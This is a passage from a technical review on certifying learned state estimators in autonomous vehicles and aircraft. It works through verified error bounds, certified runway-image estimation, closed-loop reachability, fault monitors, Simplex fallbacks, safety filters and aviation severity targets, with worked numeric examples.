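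Robust training cuts the proved bound by almost two thirds but increases the error on undisturbed readings. Wong and colleagues reduced this increase by applying robust training only to large injection quantities, where accuracy matters most. In that range, their network had an error of 3% on undisturbed readings and a proved bound of 10.7%, compared with 2.7% and 17.8% for ordinary training.

However, the bounds are averages. The solver found the worst error for each of the 1,000 test examples, and Wong and colleagues took the mean, so the error on a single example can exceed 16.5%. The proof also doesn't cover injections that differ from those in all 1,000 examples. The result is stronger than a robustness proof, because every example has a measured true value to compare against, but weaker than a bound for every state.

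### Errors that carry over

An estimator that predicts and corrects starts each step from its last estimate, so the old error is an input to the new one. Suppose an engineer can prove that each step shrinks the old error by a factor r and adds at most c:

|eₖ| ≤ r |eₖ₋₁| + c.

If r is below 1, an error that starts below c/(1 − r) stays below it. With r = 0.9 and c = 0.5 metres, the limit is 5 metres, because 0.9 × 5 + 0.5 = 5. A larger starting error shrinks towards the limit. For example, an error of 20 metres falls below 7 metres after twenty steps.

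The factor r is below 1 because the readings pull the estimate towards the truth. If the sensor drops out, no readings correct the estimate, so r becomes 1 and the bound grows by c at every step. It rises from 5 metres to 15 after twenty steps and 30 after fifty. This estimator would therefore meet the illustrative claim, which allowed dropouts of up to twenty steps and errors of up to 30 metres.

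The learned gain from an earlier section, clipped between 0.2 and 1, does worse. The disturbance there was at most 3 metres per step and the noise at most 8 metres, which gives r = 0.8, c = 4 and a limit of 20 metres. During a dropout the bound grows by 3 metres per step and exceeds 30 metres at the fourth step. After twenty steps it is 80 metres, while the Kalman filter's error under Gaussian disturbances had a standard deviation of only 4.7 metres. The bound is so much larger because it assumes that every disturbance has its maximum size and acts in the same direction, whereas random disturbances mostly cancel. An engineer who knows the statistics of the wind but uses only its maximum therefore gets a much looser bound than necessary.

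Inertial navigation is harder still, because the amount added per step grows during the outage.

For a recurrent network such as KalmanNet, the proof must also cover the network's memory. The engineer must find a set of errors and memory contents that the estimator cannot leave, whatever allowed readings it receives. The road-camera network and the fuel sensor have no memory, so their proofs avoided this problem.

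### States that no estimator can tell apart

Some error bounds cannot be proved because no estimator satisfies them. If two states produce the same readings, any estimator must return the same estimate for both. If the states are a distance d apart, that estimate is at least d/2 from one of them.

In the earlier example of a beacon beside the line, one measured distance fitted positions of both +40 and −40 metres, so no estimator that uses only this reading can have an error bound below 40 metres. More training data or a larger network wouldn't lower this limit.

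If the noise is at most 8 metres and the bias at most 6, a reading can be off by up to 14 metres in either direction, so two positions 28 metres apart can give the same reading. No estimator can then guarantee an error below 14 metres from one reading, so the two-neuron network's bound of 15 metres is within 1 metre of the best possible.

For linear systems, an engineer can check observability before training anything. A system is observable if the stacked matrices H, HF, HF² and so on have as many independent rows as the state has quantities. For example, a vehicle's state might be its position and speed, with the position growing by the speed at each step. With a position sensor, the first two rows are (1, 0) and (1, 1), so two readings determine both quantities. With only a speed sensor, every row is (0, 1), so the position never affects a reading.

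If the vehicle carries both sensors and loses the position sensor, the error it had at that moment stays and new disturbances add to it, so r becomes 1. The engineer can repeat the rank check for every sensor fault in the operational design domain by deleting the failed sensors' rows. Where the rank drops, the certificate must either allow the fault only for a limited time or require another sensor.

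### Certified estimates from runway images

The set G(x) is hard to write down for a camera, because it requires stating which images the camera could take from each position. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023), in *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis*, used geometry to solve this for runways. The runway is two lines at known positions and the camera's optics are known, so they could calculate the runway's image from any aircraft position. They wrote the calculation as a network with hand-set weights, which let them use tools for bounding network outputs.

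Their system works in five steps:

1. It divides the possible positions and pitch angles into small regions.
2. For each region, it calculates in advance which pixels a runway could light up, and makes a mask that blanks out all the others.
3. In flight, it applies every mask to the camera image and checks whether what remains forms lines at an angle and distance that are possible from that region.
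4. The region that passes is the certified set of states, and its mask removes everything except the runway from the image.
5. An ordinary trained network estimates the state from the cleaned image. If its answer lies outside the certified region, the system uses the centre of the region instead.

The error is then at most 4Lδ, where δ is the size of the regions and L is the most the aircraft's state can change per unit of movement of the runway's ends in the image. The trained network doesn't need to be verified, because the check in the last step limits this error even if the network's output is arbitrarily wrong.

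The theorem assumes that nothing else in view looks like a runway and that no other object touches the pixels around the real one. A parallel runway breaks the first assumption. The model also assumes that other objects can add bright pixels but not hide them, so the proof does not cover fog over one edge of the runway or a dead row of pixels.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry ran the experiment on a laboratory bench, with a runway 30 centimetres long and a camera 0.8 to 1 metre up and 1.6 to 1.8 metres away. Covering even this small range took 27 regions and about 9 hours of computation on a laptop processor. They recorded 1,320 images and report the error for two of them, 0.078 and 0.045, both within the bound. The work shows how to get a certified estimate from a camera, but at a scale much smaller than an airport's.

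Luo, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods*, start from realistic pictures instead. Working with Boeing, they study a network that finds 23 keypoints on a parked aircraft seen from above, and an algorithm that computes the aircraft's pose from them. They first convert the tolerated change in pose into a tolerated shift for each keypoint. A verifier then checks that no keypoint shifts by more than this for any blend of an original image with a set of disturbed versions, such as ones with different brightness or dust on the lens.

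Blending covers all levels of brightness exactly, but it doesn't cover movement, because a blend of two photographs from different places is a double exposure, not a photograph from halfway between. The result is also a robustness proof, so it gives an error bound only where someone has measured the true pose. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) addresses movement by computing bounds on each pixel directly from the camera's pose, up to 89% faster and 7% tighter than before.

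A proof about the keypoints alone does not bound the error of a complete landing system. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a detector proposes several candidate runways and a selection step keeps the one with the highest confidence. If two candidates score 0.80 and 0.79, a tiny change in the image could swap their ranking and make the estimate jump from one runway to the other, even if the keypoints of each candidate hardly move.

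### Proofs about the whole loop

An error bound matters because the controller acts on the estimate. Suppose the estimator on the 100-metre track has a verified bound of 9 metres, the disturbance is at most 3 metres, and the AI controller aims for the middle by commanding 50 − x̂. The next position will be within 12 metres of the middle, and the vehicle will stay on the stretch of track where the 9-metre bound was proved. The proof must also show that the vehicle stays there, because the bound is not guaranteed outside that stretch.

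Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, do this for more complicated motion. They treat the estimation error as an opponent that can choose any value within its bounds at any moment. For each state x and time t, they compute a safety margin V, the smallest distance to failure that this opponent can force before the end of the run. In steps of time, the calculation is roughly

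V(x, t) = the smaller of l(x) and the lowest V(x′, t + 1) over all allowed errors,

where l(x) is the present distance to failure and x′ is the state that follows. It starts at the end of the run and works backwards. A state with a positive margin is safe whatever the opponent does.

In the first example, a network uses camera images to estimate the sideways position and heading of an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. The system fails if the aircraft gets 10 metres from the centreline within 20 seconds. On a grid of about a million states, the calculation took at most 2 seconds on a graphics processor. It proved the starting state safe for error limits wide enough to contain 99.68% of the errors in a simulated test set. With limits wide enough to contain 99.7%, the controller could fail, but other settings of its two gains remained safe.

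The opponent's limits came from test data, so the estimator is still the weakest part of the proof. If images arrived once a second with independent errors, at least one of the 20 errors would exceed the limits in about 6% of runs. The proof no longer applies once that happens, though the aircraft may still stay on the runway. A verified bound on the estimator's error would fix this weakness.

In the second example, a lunar rover driving in the dark estimates its position from camera images. As during a dropout, the error bound grows with time. The limit on each position error increases by 0.1 metres per second until the rover switches on its headlights, which resets the limit to zero. Lin and colleagues computed how long the rover can safely drive without headlights from each state, and their policy switches them on just in time. For comparison, they simulated 10,000 runs with random errors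 from every state on the grid. The simulations missed many of the unsafe states that the proof had found.

On a simpler version of the rover problem, their method was also less conservative than NNV, a common verification tool whose set of possibly unsafe states was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large. The ratio mostly rose for longer runs. NNV passes simple shapes forward and rounds them outwards at each step, so the excess accumulates.

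*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) also concerns a taxiing aircraft. There, the same effect made the proofs worse when the controller ran more often, even though controllers usually work better that way.

| Control steps per second | Share of the state space proved safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |
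| Continuous | 84% |

The method divides the states into 16,384 cells and computes which cells the aircraft could reach from each one. With a heading error of 10 degrees, the aircraft moves sideways by less than a centimetre in a hundredth of a second, but each cell is more than ten centimetres wide. The error from rounding to whole cells is therefore far larger than the movement, and after many steps it dominates the result.

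For the last row, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues replaced the network with a linear formula in each cell, plus a margin to cover the difference. That result isn't fully proved, because two leading verifiers could settle whether the margins held in only about 20% of the cells, even with a 12-hour time limit for one of the verifiers. Most of the settled cells passed, and a few failed by around 5%. Widening all the margins by 10% lowered the safe share only to 83%, but most of the queries remained open.

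The proof covers 8 × 16 pixel images generated by a second network, which was trained to produce what the camera would see from a given position. In *Verification and Validation of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2024), a reachability tool verified that an air taxi would land on its pad and avoid obstacles, but only after some instances were removed by hand because they didn't reflect the real vehicle's behaviour. The removals may well have been right, but a certifying authority would want each one justified, because a proof is valuable for covering every case.

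### How large a network can be

Manino and colleagues report that current verifiers can handle networks with more than a million neurons for some properties, notably robustness to small input changes, but that going beyond a few million remains difficult. Those figures are a poor guide to error bounds, because a robustness query covers a small neighbourhood of one image, while an error bound has to cover every state in a region.

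Yang and Rinard also found that smaller tiles made the whole job slower, because there were more of them, but so did tiles above a certain size, because many more neurons in a large tile could be either on or off, which made each query much harder. For a recurrent network, the number of time steps matters too, because a proof over 100 steps has to cover 100 linked copies of the network. Even KalmanNet's compact version, with 25,000 parameters, could be too large to verify over that many steps.

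For closed loops, the number of state variables is often the tighter limit. A grid with 100 points per variable has a million points for three variables, as in the taxiing example, and a trillion for six.

### Between the proof and the vehicle

No verifier can check whether a proof covers the right set of readings. The two-neuron network's bound of 9 metres applies only when noise is at most 8 metres. If the noise is really Gaussian with a variance of 6, it exceeds 8 metres about once in 900 steps. To reach the illustrative claim's rate of one in ten million, the engineer has to allow for noise of just over 13 metres, which raises the bound to just over 14. A proof therefore moves the statistical question from the network to the sensor. This helps because engineers can measure a sensor's noise and fault rates much more easily than a network's rare errors, but it doesn't address faults that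 nobody thought of.

The network in the proof also differs from the program on the vehicle. Most verifiers treat weights and signals as exact real numbers, while computers round after every operation. Manino and colleagues give the example of x/(1 + |x|), a common replacement for sigmoid (S-shaped) functions that need more computation. In exact arithmetic it always rises with x, but in ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at 15 to 0.93749994 at 15.000003. The order of additions also affects the result, so the same network can give different outputs on different hardware. Manino and colleagues cite earlier work in which such differences were large enough to invalidate many safety proofs.

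Checking the program itself would close the gap, and software verifiers are built to do this. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 small C programs with known answers, ranging from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict in 11% of cases, a wrong one in 3% and none in the rest. The tool with the most correct verdicts, 371, also raised 121 false alarms. Another tool declared ten unsafe programs safe, which is the more dangerous mistake. The average success rate was 3% on networks trained for control tasks, which had a few hundred neurons at most.

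The margin between an error bound and the limit is usually large enough to cover some rounding error. Near 100 metres, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are less than a hundredth of a millimetre apart, so rounding errors on the line would have to grow about a millionfold to exceed the margin between a bound of 9 metres and a limit of 30. An engineer who can bound that growth can add the resulting error to the error bound. This works for smooth calculations, but not for a step that picks the candidate with the highest confidence, because a difference in the last digit can make it select the wrong runway.

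## Detecting failures in operation and switching to a fallback

A verified error bound holds only for the sensor readings its proof covers. For other readings, the vehicle needs a monitor that detects failures during operation and a simpler system that can take over.

### From the first faulty reading to recovery

The response to a sensor fault has five steps. The three-sensor example, with readings of 38, 41 and 62 metres, illustrates them.

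1. **Detect.** The readings disagree by more than noise can plausibly explain.
2. **Identify.** The first two readings differ by 3 metres, which is normal for healthy sensors. The third differs from them by 24 and 21 metres, more than six standard deviations. If only one sensor has failed, it is almost certainly the third.
3. **Exclude.** The estimate becomes the average of the first two readings, 39.5 metres, and its variance rises from 2 to 3.
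4. **Switch or degrade.** The two remaining sensors can still reveal a second fault by disagreeing, but not which of them is wrong. The vehicle might therefore slow down or end its trip early.
5. **Recover.** If the third sensor agrees with the others for long enough, the estimator readmits it.

A vehicle with only one position sensor has no second reading to check the first against, so it often can't distinguish a sensor fault from an unexpected movement.

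*Beyond Dead Reckoning* (Saad Saoud, Rakha and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for the fourth step in road tunnels, where cars lose satellite signals. Positioning is nominal while the protection level is within the alert limit and all checks pass. It is degraded when the protection level exceeds the limit or the sensors reveal less of the state than usual, and it switches to fallback when the protection level is invalid, for example because of a timing fault. In degraded mode, a controller can still use the protection level to keep a larger distance. The proposal has no test results yet.

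### The Simplex architecture

In *run-time assurance*, a simple, trusted part of a system monitors a complex part and overrides it when necessary. The best-known form is the *Simplex architecture*. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three components: a high-performance controller, a high-assurance controller, and a decision module. The decision module switches to the high-assurance controller when the high-performance controller may act unsafely, and switches back when the vehicle is safe and stable.

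The high-assurance controller is certified for a *region of attraction*, the set of states from which it can bring the vehicle back safely. Suppose this region extends 25 metres either side of the track, and the learned controller can move the vehicle at most 5 metres further out in one step. If the decision module has the exact position, it can wait to switch controllers until the vehicle is 20 metres from the track. If the position estimate can be off by 9 metres, the module has to switch when the estimated distance reaches 11 metres.

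The decision module therefore depends on the state estimate too. If an undetected fault makes the estimate 30 metres wrong, the module can leave the learned controller active far outside the region. Simplex was designed to catch bad control actions, and applying it to a learned estimator puts more demands on the trusted parts.

| Part | What needs certifying |
|---|---|
| Learned estimator or controller | That it can't disrupt the other parts, for example by overloading a shared computer |
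| Monitor | That it reacts to dangerous failures in time, using data the fault has not corrupted |
| Fallback | That it keeps the vehicle safe from every state in a stated set, with the sensors that remain |
| Switch | That the takeover works and is fast enough |

A small region of attraction forces an early switch to the fallback, so the learned controller gets little use. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this with several high-assurance controllers. During operation, their system constructs a safe region for the current context and chooses between the controllers. They report that the system, using a learned controller trained by imitation, stayed safe when they injected faults.

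Perception Simplex applies the architecture to obstacle detection in cars. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a learned system drives while a classical lidar algorithm looks for obstacles the learned system has missed. The classical algorithm is guaranteed to detect any obstacle at distance x that is at least kx + b high, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. This guarantee gives a provably safe top speed. For example, if detection is guaranteed from 50 metres, a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared can drive at up to 22 metres per second, before allowing for reaction time.

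The only override in Perception Simplex is a full stop. In the new design, the trusted layer first tells the learned layer which constraint it violated and asks for another action. It overrides only if the second action also fails the check. Bansal and colleagues prove that the chosen action is always safe under three assumptions:

- Every action that passes the check really is safe.
- The vehicle starts in a set of states where a safe action always exists and leads back into the set.
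- The trusted layer is operating within its stated limits.

A lidar fault can violate the third assumption, and the theorem then gives no guarantee.

The new design also lets the trusted layer use some learned outputs, which certification standards normally prohibit. Bansal and colleagues start with outputs that have no path to or from the learned obstacle detector in a graph of how faults spread. Their example is lane detection, which reads the same sensors but doesn't use the obstacle detector's results. This independence is too weak for sensor faults, because one dirty camera could corrupt both outputs.

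### Alarm thresholds from error bounds

Engineers usually set a monitor's alarm threshold by trial and error on recorded data. They can instead calculate the largest possible difference between a network's prediction and the next reading when everything works, and raise an alarm when the difference exceeds that limit.

*Performance Bounds for Neural Network Estimators* (Hashemi, Fazlyab and Ruths, 2021) gives an upper limit on the false-alarm rate of a fault detector that uses an autoregressive network, which predicts the next sensor reading from the last few. In the example of the line, a very simple version predicts that the next reading will be the last one plus the command. The noise in each reading is within 4.8 metres with 95% probability. The prediction and the new reading may each be off by that much, so the alarm sounds when they differ by more than 9.6 metres. A false alarm requires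 noise of more than 4.8 metres in at least one of the two readings, so the false-alarm rate is at most 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%.

For a network that uses the current reading and N earlier ones, the same argument gives a limit of

1 − pᴺ⁺²,

where p is the probability that the noise in one reading stays within its region. The difficult part is calculating how far a real network can spread the noise in its inputs. Hashemi and colleagues solved this with an optimisation method that encloses all possible outputs in an ellipsoid.

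In a simulation of a slider on a rotating beam, with p = 95% and one earlier reading, the limit on the false-alarm rate was 14.26% and the actual rate was 0.7%. The gap is so large because the noise in two readings rarely adds up in the worst way. For the same reason, the actual rate in the simple version on the line is about 0.6% if we ignore the disturbance, as the method does.

An offset of about twice the noise's standard deviation in each coordinate raised the alarm rate to 25% of steps. A constant offset would be harder to detect on the line, where it shifts the prediction and the next reading equally and so disappears from their difference after one step. The simulated slider turned by 108 degrees between readings, so the offsets in old and new readings didn't cancel.

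The guarantee assumes independent noise of known size and a network whose prediction error is small enough to ignore. The networks had only 12 and 25 neurons. A certificate would also need a far lower limit than 14%. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 would roughly double the width of each noise region, so larger faults would go undetected.

A threshold can also help identify the faulty sensor. *Sensor Fault Detection and Isolation in Autonomous Nonlinear Systems* (Cao, Niazi and colleagues, 2023) uses a neural observer (an observer is a state estimator that usually doesn't use noise statistics). The observer feeds the sensor readings into a stable linear system with many more variables than the state, and a neural network converts these variables into a state estimate. Each sensor's alarm threshold is the sum of the largest possible noise, the network's error and the effect of noise on the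 observer.

The threshold may be too low to rule out false alarms. Cao and colleagues took the network's error from test data, so the error could be larger on other data. Their proof also multiplies the observer's noise by the largest factor by which the network can amplify a change in its input, but the published formula omits this factor. If the factor is above 1, the formula can set the threshold too low.

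A large deviation at one sensor doesn't show that that sensor is faulty, because the network mixes all the readings and one bad sensor can disturb every prediction. Cao and colleagues therefore measured how suddenly each deviation changed and set the threshold from fault-free simulations. In a simulated network of ten oscillators with five sensors, this identified sensors that failed completely or jumped. A smooth fault triggered the alarm, but the method couldn't identify the sensor. The observer followed the faulty reading, so the deviation shrank again, just as the innovation does on the line.

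Neither method guarantees that a fault will be detected, because a limit on normal behaviour controls only false alarms. In the simple version on the line, a sudden jump must be at least about 20 metres for the first faulty reading to trigger the alarm 99.9% of the time.

With the innovation test's rate of one false alarm in 370 steps, a trip of 1,000 steps has a 93% chance of at least one. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) provides a stronger guarantee by limiting the probability of any false alarm across all sampling times. Its monitor checks whether a function of the state falls on average, as a safety proof requires. Because the method requires the state to be known, it would need adapting to monitor an estimator.

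Guaranteeing few false alarms over a whole trip makes faults harder to detect. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 1% over 1,000 steps, the innovation threshold on the line must rise from 9 to about 13 metres. The chance of catching the first reading with a 6-metre bias then falls from 15.9% to 0.8%.

### Four kinds of fallback

After an alarm, the vehicle needs another source for its state or a way to manage without one.

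| Fallback | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Classical filter running in parallel | Healthy sensors and a motion model | Has the same faulty readings if it shares the sensor |
| Dead reckoning | A good last estimate and a motion model | Its error grows until readings return |
| Second learned estimator | A correct diagnosis and training for the remaining sensors | Needs its own evidence for each set of sensors |
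| Safe manoeuvre | Somewhere to stop, land or wait | May not exist for every vehicle or place |

A parallel classical filter protects against failures of the network. The average of the three sensors has a protection level of 13.3 metres, so a learned estimate within 16.7 metres of it has an error of at most 30 metres, at the same integrity risk. A monitor can enforce this limit without information about the network by switching to the average whenever the two differ by more than 16.7 metres. But if both estimators depend on a single biased sensor, their estimates can agree and both be wrong.

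Dead reckoning continues from the last estimate using the commands or inertial sensors. It doesn't need the failed position sensor, but it keeps any error the sensor had already caused.

Results from networks trained to cope with missing Doppler beams suggest that a second learned estimator could be more accurate. But a vehicle with five sensors has five possible single failures and ten possible pairs, and an engineer needs test evidence for all fifteen cases, whether one network or several handle them. If the monitor excludes the wrong sensor, the second estimator relies on data from the faulty sensor. The second estimator may also share weaknesses with the first if both learned from the same recorded trips.

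A safe fallback manoeuvre can reduce the need for a state estimate. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) uses model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first and then plans again. Each plan must include a route to a *recovery set*, a set of states in which the vehicle can remain safely without full knowledge of its state, such as being stopped on a hard shoulder. The vehicle plans this route while its sensors still work. In simulation, the monitor sometimes triggered the fallback when no violation would have occurred. The method also doesn't allow a return to normal operation.

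Stopping was enough for the robot in *InFeR*, but a fixed-wing drone would have to circle, and if it has no position sensor, the wind can blow it into an obstacle.

### The time budget

Suppose the fallback on the line is to brake and stop within 15 metres of a chosen point, with three standard deviations as the margin for error. The estimate has a variance of 2 when the readings stop, and each step of dead reckoning adds 1. After n steps, the requirement is

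3 × √(2 + n) ≤ 15,

which gives n ≤ 23. The safe manoeuvre must be finished 23 steps after the last good reading.

Detection and switching use up part of this time. If the monitor needs three steps to confirm the fault and the switch takes one, 19 steps remain for the manoeuvre. If braking cuts the vehicle's speed by 1 metre per step at every step, the vehicle needs 10 steps to stop from 10 metres per step, but 20 steps from 20 metres per step, which is one too many. This fallback therefore limits the vehicle's speed even when all its sensors are healthy.

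The budget depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Situation | Steps available |
|---|---|
| Healthy estimate at the start | 23 |
| 6-metre bias already in the estimate | 7 |
| Disturbance twice as large as assumed | 5 |
| Healthy estimate, but a risk of one in ten million | 5 |

The second row follows because the bias leaves only 9 of the 15 metres for random error. If the vehicle stores its recent estimates and commands, it can recover some of the loss. For example, if the monitor finds that the bias began five steps ago, the vehicle can return to the estimate from before the bias and recalculate its position using the commands issued since. The variance is then 2 + 5, and 18 steps remain instead of 7. This requires knowing when the fault began, or at least a time before which the sensor was certainly healthy.

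Slow drift is the hardest case. At 0.3 metres per step, the mean error reaches 10.8 metres after about 38 steps, which leaves no time for the manoeuvre. A monitor that averages the innovations needs about a hundred steps to detect this drift, so a fallback triggered by its alarm will usually start too late.

The vehicle can also calculate in advance how long an estimate will remain usable. Saad Saoud and colleagues want every position message to include a validity horizon, the time after which the vehicle must stop relying on it.

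### Safety filters that allow for estimation error

Switching replaces one controller with another, whereas a *safety filter* changes each command only as much as necessary to keep the system safe. A common type uses a *control barrier function* h, which is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The filter limits how fast h may fall, and the limit is stricter near the boundary.

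On the line, let h be the distance to a wall, and let the vehicle use up at most half of it in one step. At 10 metres from the wall, it may move 5 metres closer. If the estimate can be off by 4 metres, the wall may be only 6 metres away, so the filter allows 3 metres. With an error bound of 15 metres after a long dropout, the permitted command is −2.5 metres, and the vehicle has to back away. (This leaves out the disturbance.)

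With obstacles in two dimensions, the filter also has to choose a direction. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) describes two existing approaches. Point-based filters calculate the limit at the estimated state and add a margin, which can be too small when the error is large. Set-based filters look for one command that is safe for every possible state. If the vehicle could be on either side of the direct line to an obstacle, turning left may be correct for some states and wrong for others, so the filter may hardly let the vehicle move.

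Rober and colleagues propose two filters. The first, DMR-CBF, calculates the worst-case change in h without a command over all possible states, but calculates the command's effect only at the estimated state. Its command is guaranteed safe if it passes a subsequent check. The second, NMR-CBF, replaces the worst-case calculation with a neural network and has no formal guarantee. They simulated 1,000 quadrotor flights past an obstacle for each filter at two levels of estimation error, the second three times the first.

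| Filter | Unsafe flights, small error | Unsafe flights, large error | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard barrier function | 0.1% | 17.7% | 0.47 ms |
| Point-based, adaptive (R-CBF-QP) | 0% | 15.7% | 0.54 ms |
| Set-based (Duality CBF) | 0% | 0% | 45.28 ms |
| DMR-CBF | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| NMR-CBF | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

The set-based filter was also safe in this test and failed to reach the goal in time in only 2 to 3% of flights. The new filters' main advantage here is speed. The absence of unsafe flights in 1,000 is evidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. This bound is useful for comparing filters but is far from a certification target.

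Rober and colleagues also tested NMR-CBF on a Unitree Go2 robot dog, which underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18%. They added a sideways bias of 15 centimetres to its estimate. The standard filter kept the robot safe in seven of ten trials, and NMR-CBF did so in all ten. If the two filters were equally safe, all three collisions would still happen with the standard filter about one time in ten by chance. NMR-CBF was given an error bound that covered both the drift and the injected bias. Real sensor faults don't come with such a bound, so this kind of filter needs a protection level or a verified error bound from another source.

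Belief-based barrier functions use the estimator's covariance instead of a fixed bound. *Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise* (Walia, Black and colleagues, 2025) requires the average over the worst 0.1% of possible states to be safe. For a normal distribution, this means a margin of 3.37 standard deviations. On the line, the margin is 4.8 metres in normal operation and 15.8 metres after a twenty-step dropout.

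Walia and colleagues simulated a vehicle following a wavy path, with readings only every ten seconds from a sensor whose noise grew with the measured value. No runs failed with a filter that modelled this noise, compared with about 14% with an ordinary extended Kalman filter. (The table gives 13.821%, which is impossible with the stated 100 runs.) The sensor also read 10% too high on average, and only the first filter allowed for this, so an uncorrected calibration error may explain much of the difference.

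The ordinary filter's errors were much larger than the other filter's, but its average reported covariance was less than half as large. Margins based on an estimator's belief therefore shrink when the estimator becomes overconfident. With the 6-metre bias on the line, the reported variance stays at 2 and the margin stays at 4.8 metres, which is less than the bias alone.

In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) designed a filter for drones whose sensors are under attack. One component works out which states are plausible given the readings, and another finds the safe command closest to the intended one. Suppose two position sensors read 38 and 62 metres and an attacker may control one of them. The vehicle could be near either position, so a cautious filter permits only commands that are safe at both. The filter doesn't need to identify the faulty sensor, but the vehicle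 loses some freedom of movement. Tan and colleagues report that the filter kept the system safe in simulations and drone experiments, assuming limited noise.

### False alarms and repeated switching

A false alarm can be a safety problem as well as a nuisance. Suppose each emergency stop has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident, such as a collision with another car. If false alarms trigger a stop once every 370 steps on average, these unnecessary stops alone create an accident risk of about 2.7 in 10 million per step, almost three times the limit in the illustrative claim.

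One remedy is to wait for two alarms in a row. This reduces the false-alarm rate on the line from one in 370 to about one in 137,000. For a frozen sensor on a moving vehicle, it delays detection by only a step or so. It is a poor choice for the 6-metre bias, because the innovations shrink so quickly that the chance of both of the first two faulty readings triggering the alarm is less than 1%.

A monitor that uses the same threshold to switch to the fallback and to switch back can do so repeatedly when the measured quantity stays near that threshold. Switching between two controllers at the wrong moments can make a vehicle unstable, even if each controller is stable on its own. Jäger and colleagues therefore analyse their set of fallback controllers as one switching system. They note that safety filters have a similar problem, called chattering, in which the command jumps rapidly between values.

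The usual solution is to make the condition for leaving the fallback stricter than the condition for entering it. A vehicle might switch to its fallback when the protection level exceeds 30 metres and switch back only after the level has stayed below 25 metres for ten steps. Saad Saoud and colleagues propose a similar rule for satellite readings after a tunnel. The estimator uses the readings again only after several in a row agree with the prediction, and after further checks against the map, the vehicle's motion and the timestamps. It then gradually increases their influence.

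This check gets weaker as the outage gets longer. After twenty missed readings on the line, the next innovation has a standard deviation of 5.4 metres, so a limit of three standard deviations accepts any difference up to 16 metres. A spoofed position that is 10 metres wrong passes about 87% of the time. Repeating the check helps less than it seems, because every comparison uses the same drifting estimate. A receiver that still has false satellite data in memory could therefore pass and cause a new fault later.

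### What a certified fallback saves

The argument that a certified fallback makes it unnecessary to certify the learned estimator assumes that a trusted monitor will always switch to the fallback in time. If it does, the estimator's errors cannot endanger the vehicle.

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) makes this argument precise. At each step, a verifier approves a set of actions and a learned component proposes an action. The vehicle carries out the proposal if the verifier has approved it and otherwise engages the fallback. A design-time certificate then guarantees safety, except for a small residual risk, for any learned component in a stated class. But the fallback can be relied on only if the verifier has made no mistake at any earlier step, since a wrongly approved action may already have put the vehicle in a state from which the fallback can't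 save it.

The argument therefore depends on three conditions, all of which a sensor fault can violate. The monitor must catch the failure in time, which it doesn't do for the slow drift on the line. The fallback must not depend on the failed sensor, which rules out a parallel filter that uses that sensor. The vehicle must also be in a recoverable state when it switches to the fallback. Schiaparelli's software detected that its radar and inertial measurements disagreed, but the lander couldn't pause its descent and had no second attitude estimate.

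When the conditions hold, the fallback still doesn't remove the need for evidence about the learned part, but it greatly reduces how much is needed. The risk per step is roughly

rate of dangerous failures × chance that the monitor or fallback fails to handle one.

If the limit is one failure in ten million steps, the learned estimator could fail once in 10,000 steps, provided the monitor and fallback handle all but one in 1,000 of those failures. Demonstrating the first rate takes about 30,000 test steps without a failure, and demonstrating the second takes about 3,000 injected failures, all handled correctly. Testing the learned estimator alone against the full limit would take about 30 million steps without a failure. Design-time evidence also supplies the bounds and safe states that the monitor relies on. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026)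 accordingly treats run-time assurance as a complement to testing and verification.

Multiplying the two factors is valid only if the injected failures are as easy to handle as the real ones. An average over many kinds of fault can hide one that the monitor almost never catches. For a slow drift in the only position sensor, the second factor, the probability that a failure is not handled, is close to 1, so the fallback hardly reduces the risk. The evidence then has to show that such drifts occur less than once in ten million steps, or the vehicle needs another source of position.

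## What regulators ask for and how the evidence fits together

A monitor and a fallback can greatly reduce the calculated risk of a learned estimator. The acceptable risk depends on how a wrong estimate would affect the aircraft.

### From severity to a target

Certification of an aircraft system starts with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list what the system does, consider what would happen if each function stopped or gave wrong results without warning, and rate the severity. The rating sets a target for how rarely the failure may occur. It also sets a *development assurance level* (DAL), which determines how rigorously engineers must develop and check the parts involved. These are the customary values for large aeroplanes:

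| Severity of the failure | Highest probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (loss of the aircraft or many deaths) | 1 in a billion | A |
| Hazardous (serious injuries, or a crew near its limits) | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major (clearly smaller safety margins) | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor (slightly more work for the crew) | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | No target | E |

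The illustrative claim for the vehicle on a line allows one failure in ten million steps. At one step per second, that is about one failure in 2,800 hours, which meets only the target for minor failures. If the failure would be catastrophic, the limit would be about 3 failures in ten trillion steps. The estimator's own limit would have to be lower still, because the target covers every cause of the failure.

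### What testing can show

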